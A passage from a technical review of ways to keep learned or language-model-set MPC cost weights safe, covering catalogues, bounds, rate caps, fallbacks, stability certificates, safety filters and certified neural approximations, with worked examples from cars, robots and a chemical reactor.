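The test is too small to prove that. The untrained network used only part of the catalogue. A catalogue of 26 entries has 650 possible switches from one entry to another, and a 110-second run allows only 68. One run can therefore test at most about a tenth of the possible switches, each at a single speed and place on the track.

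Switching can also put the car in states that never arose when an entry ran alone, and the catalogue's penalties may be too low for those states. For example, suppose the one-dimensional system has weights (1, 1), an input limit of 0.5 and a penalty of 1 per unit of violation. From x = 1, a penalty of 0.62 is enough, so the controller stays within the limit. From x = 1.2, the penalty would have to be 1.27, so the controller exceeds the limit and applies −0.55. This entry would pass every test that started at x = 1.1 or below, but it would break the limit if the system switched to this entry at x = 1.2.

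Designers can remove this problem by taking the penalties out of the catalogue and fixing them at values high enough for every entry. A shared terminal set and terminal law would allow them to prove recursive feasibility. An interval of 80 control steps may already satisfy the waiting-time condition for stability, but to confirm this they would have to calculate how quickly the cost falls under each entry.

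These proofs rely on the controller's model of the car, so testing is still necessary. Engineers could simulate all 650 switches, each from 20 states that the outgoing entry produces, for a total of 13,000 short simulations. They could then run long random sequences. If 3,000 runs of 110 seconds each (92 hours of simulated driving) produced no failure, the failure rate for such runs would be below 0.1% with 95% confidence. Random choices may still miss a rare bad sequence, so engineers could also train a second network to look for sequences that break the limits.

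### Bounds on each weight

A bound on each weight, such as the tanh formula in the 2026 racing controller, prevents negative and very large outputs but allows many more combinations than a catalogue. If two weights can each lie between 0.1 and 10, their ratio can range from 0.01 to 100. In the one-dimensional system, those ratios correspond to gains from 0.10 to 0.99.

A weight can be within its bounds and still be wrong for the situation. The Delft car collided during its lane merge even though its scores were inside the allowed range, because those scores were meant for a clear road. A range can also be too wide. Baumann and colleagues give their language model a minimum, a maximum and a default for every setting it may change. The safety margin at the edge of the track has a default of 0.45 and a minimum of 0, so the model can remove the margin without leaving its bounds.

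Some limits hold without any bounds on the weights. *Safe and Stable Closed-Loop Learning for Neural-Network-Supported Model Predictive Control* (2024) points out that MPC respects its input limits whatever its parameters are, but doesn't necessarily respect limits on the state. For example, a controller sets a car's steering angle directly, but the car's position also depends on how the real car responds.

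### Limits on how fast weights change

*SRL-MPC* (Han, Gao and colleagues, 2026) bounds the values a network can set and caps each change to them. The robots have random polygonal shapes and cross a crowded 10-metre square. Every 0.1 seconds, the network adjusts each robot's weight on following its path, its weight on control effort and the distance it tries to keep from others. The penalty for getting too close has a fixed weight.

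The caps on how fast each weight can change are uneven. The path weight can range from 0.01 to 1 and change by up to 0.5 per step, so it can rise from 0.01 to 0.51, a factor of 51, in a tenth of a second. The effort weight needs 20 steps to cross its range. Capping the percentage change instead would restrict both weights more consistently, and the stability argument for small changes requires that kind of cap.

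Han and colleagues compared the network against fixed weights and against a simple rule that switches between two settings when a robot has been almost stationary for ten steps. Each result covers 100 simulated episodes, and an episode succeeds only if every robot reaches its goal.

| Robots | Controller | Success | Collision | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Fixed weights | 75% | 5% | 20% |
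| 20 | Two-setting rule | 85% | 1% | 14% |
| 20 | Network | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| 25 | Fixed weights | 68% | 13% | 19% |
| 25 | Two-setting rule | 75% | 2% | 23% |
| 25 | Network | 92% | 6% | 2% |

The network had by far the most successes, but it had 12 collisions in 200 episodes, compared with three for the rule. The rule has no cap and jumps from one end of each weight's range to the other. The caps therefore did not make the network the safest controller, and an operator who considers a collision much worse than a delay might prefer the rule.

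A cap on how much a weight can change per round limits the effect of a single bad output but does not stop a slow drift. *Let the Agent Steer* (2026) describes a ranking system in which a language model repeatedly multiplies penalty weights, and software keeps those weights between limits such as 1,000 and 80,000. If the only restriction were a 10% cap on each round's change, a weight could still grow from 1,000 to 80,000 in 46 rounds.

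Caps also delay changes that must happen immediately, such as a higher weight on steering accuracy when the car reaches a bend. In a catalogue method, moving gradually between entries would make the controller use untested intermediate weights.

### Falling back to earlier weights

A language model may time out or return an answer that the software cannot read. Wadayama (2026), in *LLM-Steered Power Allocation for Parallel QPSK-AWGN Channels*, deals with this in a simulated radio system, where a language model sets the weights on eight channels that share a power budget. The software handles each answer in this order:

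1. If the call fails or the answer has the wrong format, it keeps the current weights.
2. Otherwise, it replaces negative weights with zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1. If all the weights are zero, it uses equal weights.
3. It moves the current weights halfway towards the new ones.

A wrong answer in a valid format passes all these checks. The halfway rule cuts its effect in half, and a correct answer afterward reduces it to a quarter. Five identical wrong answers in a row would still move the weights 97% of the way to the wrong values.

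Earlier weights can also become unsuitable. If a car leaves the motorway while the language model is unavailable, it will keep its motorway weights in town. A designer could give every set of weights an expiry time, after which the controller returns to a tested default. Switching to the default needs the same testing as any other switch.

Wadayama's optimiser scales every allocation back to the power budget, whatever weights the language model sets. But the language model can also change the budget within a fixed range, so the only limit it cannot change is the top of that range.

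### One certificate for a whole region

It would be better to prove a property once for every output in a permitted region. Even a faulty network could not then violate it, provided the software kept the outputs inside the region. *Probabilistically safe and efficient model-based reinforcement learning* (2025) applies this idea to the parameters of control barrier functions, which limit how quickly a system may approach a boundary. In a simple form, the condition is

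h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) h(current state),

where h is positive inside the safe region and zero at its boundary. For a car approaching a parked lorry, h could be the distance to the lorry minus the braking distance. If h is 20 metres, γ = 0.2 requires at least 16 metres to remain after the next step, and γ = 0.8 requires at least 4. For any γ between 0 and 1, h cannot become negative as long as the controller satisfies the condition. Learning can therefore adjust γ freely within that interval. Random disturbances weaken the guarantee to a probability.

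Perez, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for a weight in the cost in *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints*. Their controller has no terminal set. It optimises the plan past the usual horizon and multiplies the cost of the extra stretch by a weight. For each weight, they certify a region of starting states from which the controller always has a plan and the system converges. The regions grow with the weight, so a weight that is large enough for a given state can be raised without losing the certificate.

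A model could choose any weight above that minimum, but the certificate assumes that the weight then stays the same. Frequent changes would need a further proof. The result also covers only one weight, so it does not apply to a network that changes seven.

If no certificate covers the whole region, the software can check each change separately. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust MPC* (2019) restricts parameter updates so that the new control problem still has a solution. With a correctly designed robust MPC, this restriction is enough for recursive feasibility. Neither approach shows that the weights are good. A certified controller can still be slow or uncomfortable, and its certificate may not hold if the tyres have less grip than the model assumes.

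### Filtering the final command

A safety filter checks the command about to reach the vehicle, regardless of the weights used to produce it. *Adaptive Model Predictive Safety Certification for Learning-based Control* (2021) describes one that searches for a sequence of inputs leading from the current state to a terminal safe set. If the proposed command can start such a sequence, the filter passes it on. Otherwise, it changes the command.

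Suppose the car that needs 40 metres to stop from 20 m/s is 41 metres from the parked lorry. If the controller holds that speed for another 0.1 seconds, only 39 metres will remain. The smallest safe change is to brake at about 2.5 m/s² during this step. After that, only full braking will avoid the lorry.

The filter prevents the collision but not the hard braking, because the weights that delayed the braking are still in use. It also relies on a model of the car and on detecting the lorry. If the controller already has hard constraints and a suitable terminal set, a filter with the same model repeats much of what the controller does. A filter adds more protection to a controller with soft constraints, such as the Delft car's sampling planner.

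### Delay and stability with a language model

Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, survey systems in which a language model supervises a faster controller. They treat the model's response time as a delay, a failed call as a lost message, and a plausible but wrong answer as a disturbance. Control engineers already have methods for analysing all three.

The delay is longer than the response time, because the controller keeps each answer until the next one arrives. If software calls the model every three seconds and each answer takes two, the weights in use can be based on information up to five seconds old. At 20 m/s, the car travels 100 metres in that time. One failed call raises the maximum age to eight seconds.

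Late weights can do much less harm than late commands. In tests by Han and colleagues with 15 robots, delaying the network's weights by 0.5 seconds left the success rate at 100%. Delaying the robots' commands caused collisions in 17% of episodes at 0.2 seconds and in 98% at 0.3 seconds. These robots move at about 1 m/s. Cars move faster, so their weights may go out of date sooner.

For stability, Du and Chan propose a template with three requirements:

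- With ideal settings, the controller must keep the effect of any bounded disturbance bounded.
- The size of the language model's errors must have a known bound, at least with a known probability.
- A small error in the settings must cause only a small change in the command.

The system's remaining error should then grow with both the bound on the model's errors and the time between calls to the model. Du and Chan call this a design template, not a theorem.

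A known error bound is the hardest requirement for language models to meet in general, because they can be confident when they are wrong. It is easier to meet for weights. If the software keeps a weight between 0.1 and 10, the weight's error can't exceed 9.9, although a guarantee based on such a large error may be too loose to be useful. Some weighted sums don't meet the requirement that small errors have small effects, such as the one that makes the delivery robot jump between routes.

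Du and Chan classify designs in which a language model supervises a fast controller as preserving that controller's stability. Stability is not guaranteed when the model changes the weights, because switching between controllers that are each stable can still make a system unstable. They acknowledge elsewhere that researchers have barely analysed stability when a language model switches the controller's mode, and they found almost no formal stability proofs for systems with a language model in the loop.

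### Certifying a network that replaces MPC

A network can also replace the controller entirely. Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, train a network to copy an MPC controller and give conditions under which the copy keeps its guarantees:

1. The designer chooses ε, the largest acceptable difference between the network's command and the MPC controller's.
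2. The designer tightens the MPC controller's limits so that it can tolerate an input error of that size.
3. The software runs the MPC controller at enough states for every possible state to be within a distance δ of a training example, where

   δ = (ε − ε_D)/(L_MPC + L_NN).

4. The network learns to reproduce the commands, with an error of at most ε_D on the training examples.

L_MPC and L_NN are the maximum rates at which the two controllers' commands change with the state. The formula ensures that neither command changes too much between a training example and nearby states.

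For a simulated chemical reactor with four state variables, ε was 0.05, or 10% of the input range, and δ was 0.006. Covering the states took 6.4 million examples. The network computed each command in 0.59 milliseconds, about 35 times faster than MPC, which took 20.73 milliseconds. The network's largest error in 16,000 evaluations was 0.0009, far below the permitted 0.05.

The certificate is not a complete guarantee. Alsmeier and colleagues estimated L_MPC from 10,000 sampled states, so the true maximum may be higher. The certificate also requires the nearest training example to lie in the same smooth region of the MPC law, and they acknowledge that close spacing alone does not ensure this.

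The number of examples also grows quickly with the number of inputs. At the spacing used for the reactor, one more input would multiply the number of examples by roughly 70. At the MPC controller's measured speed, computing the commands would then take about 15 weeks instead of 37 hours. The copy also works for only one set of weights. To copy a controller with seven changing weights, the network would need six extra inputs, one for each independent ratio, which is far more than this method can cover.

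A network that only sets the weights doesn't need such coverage to respect the hard constraints, because the MPC controller still enforces them. The designer has to prove that the controller works for all permitted weights and all permitted changes between them, and can then use any network whose outputs stay within those limits. This approach is slower because the optimiser still has to run at every step.

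Certifying that the weights suit the situation is harder. Alsmeier and colleagues can compare each copied command with MPC's own, but there are usually no correct weights to compare a weight-setting network's output with. Engineers therefore have to judge the weights by driving the car, in simulation or on the road, and measuring the result.
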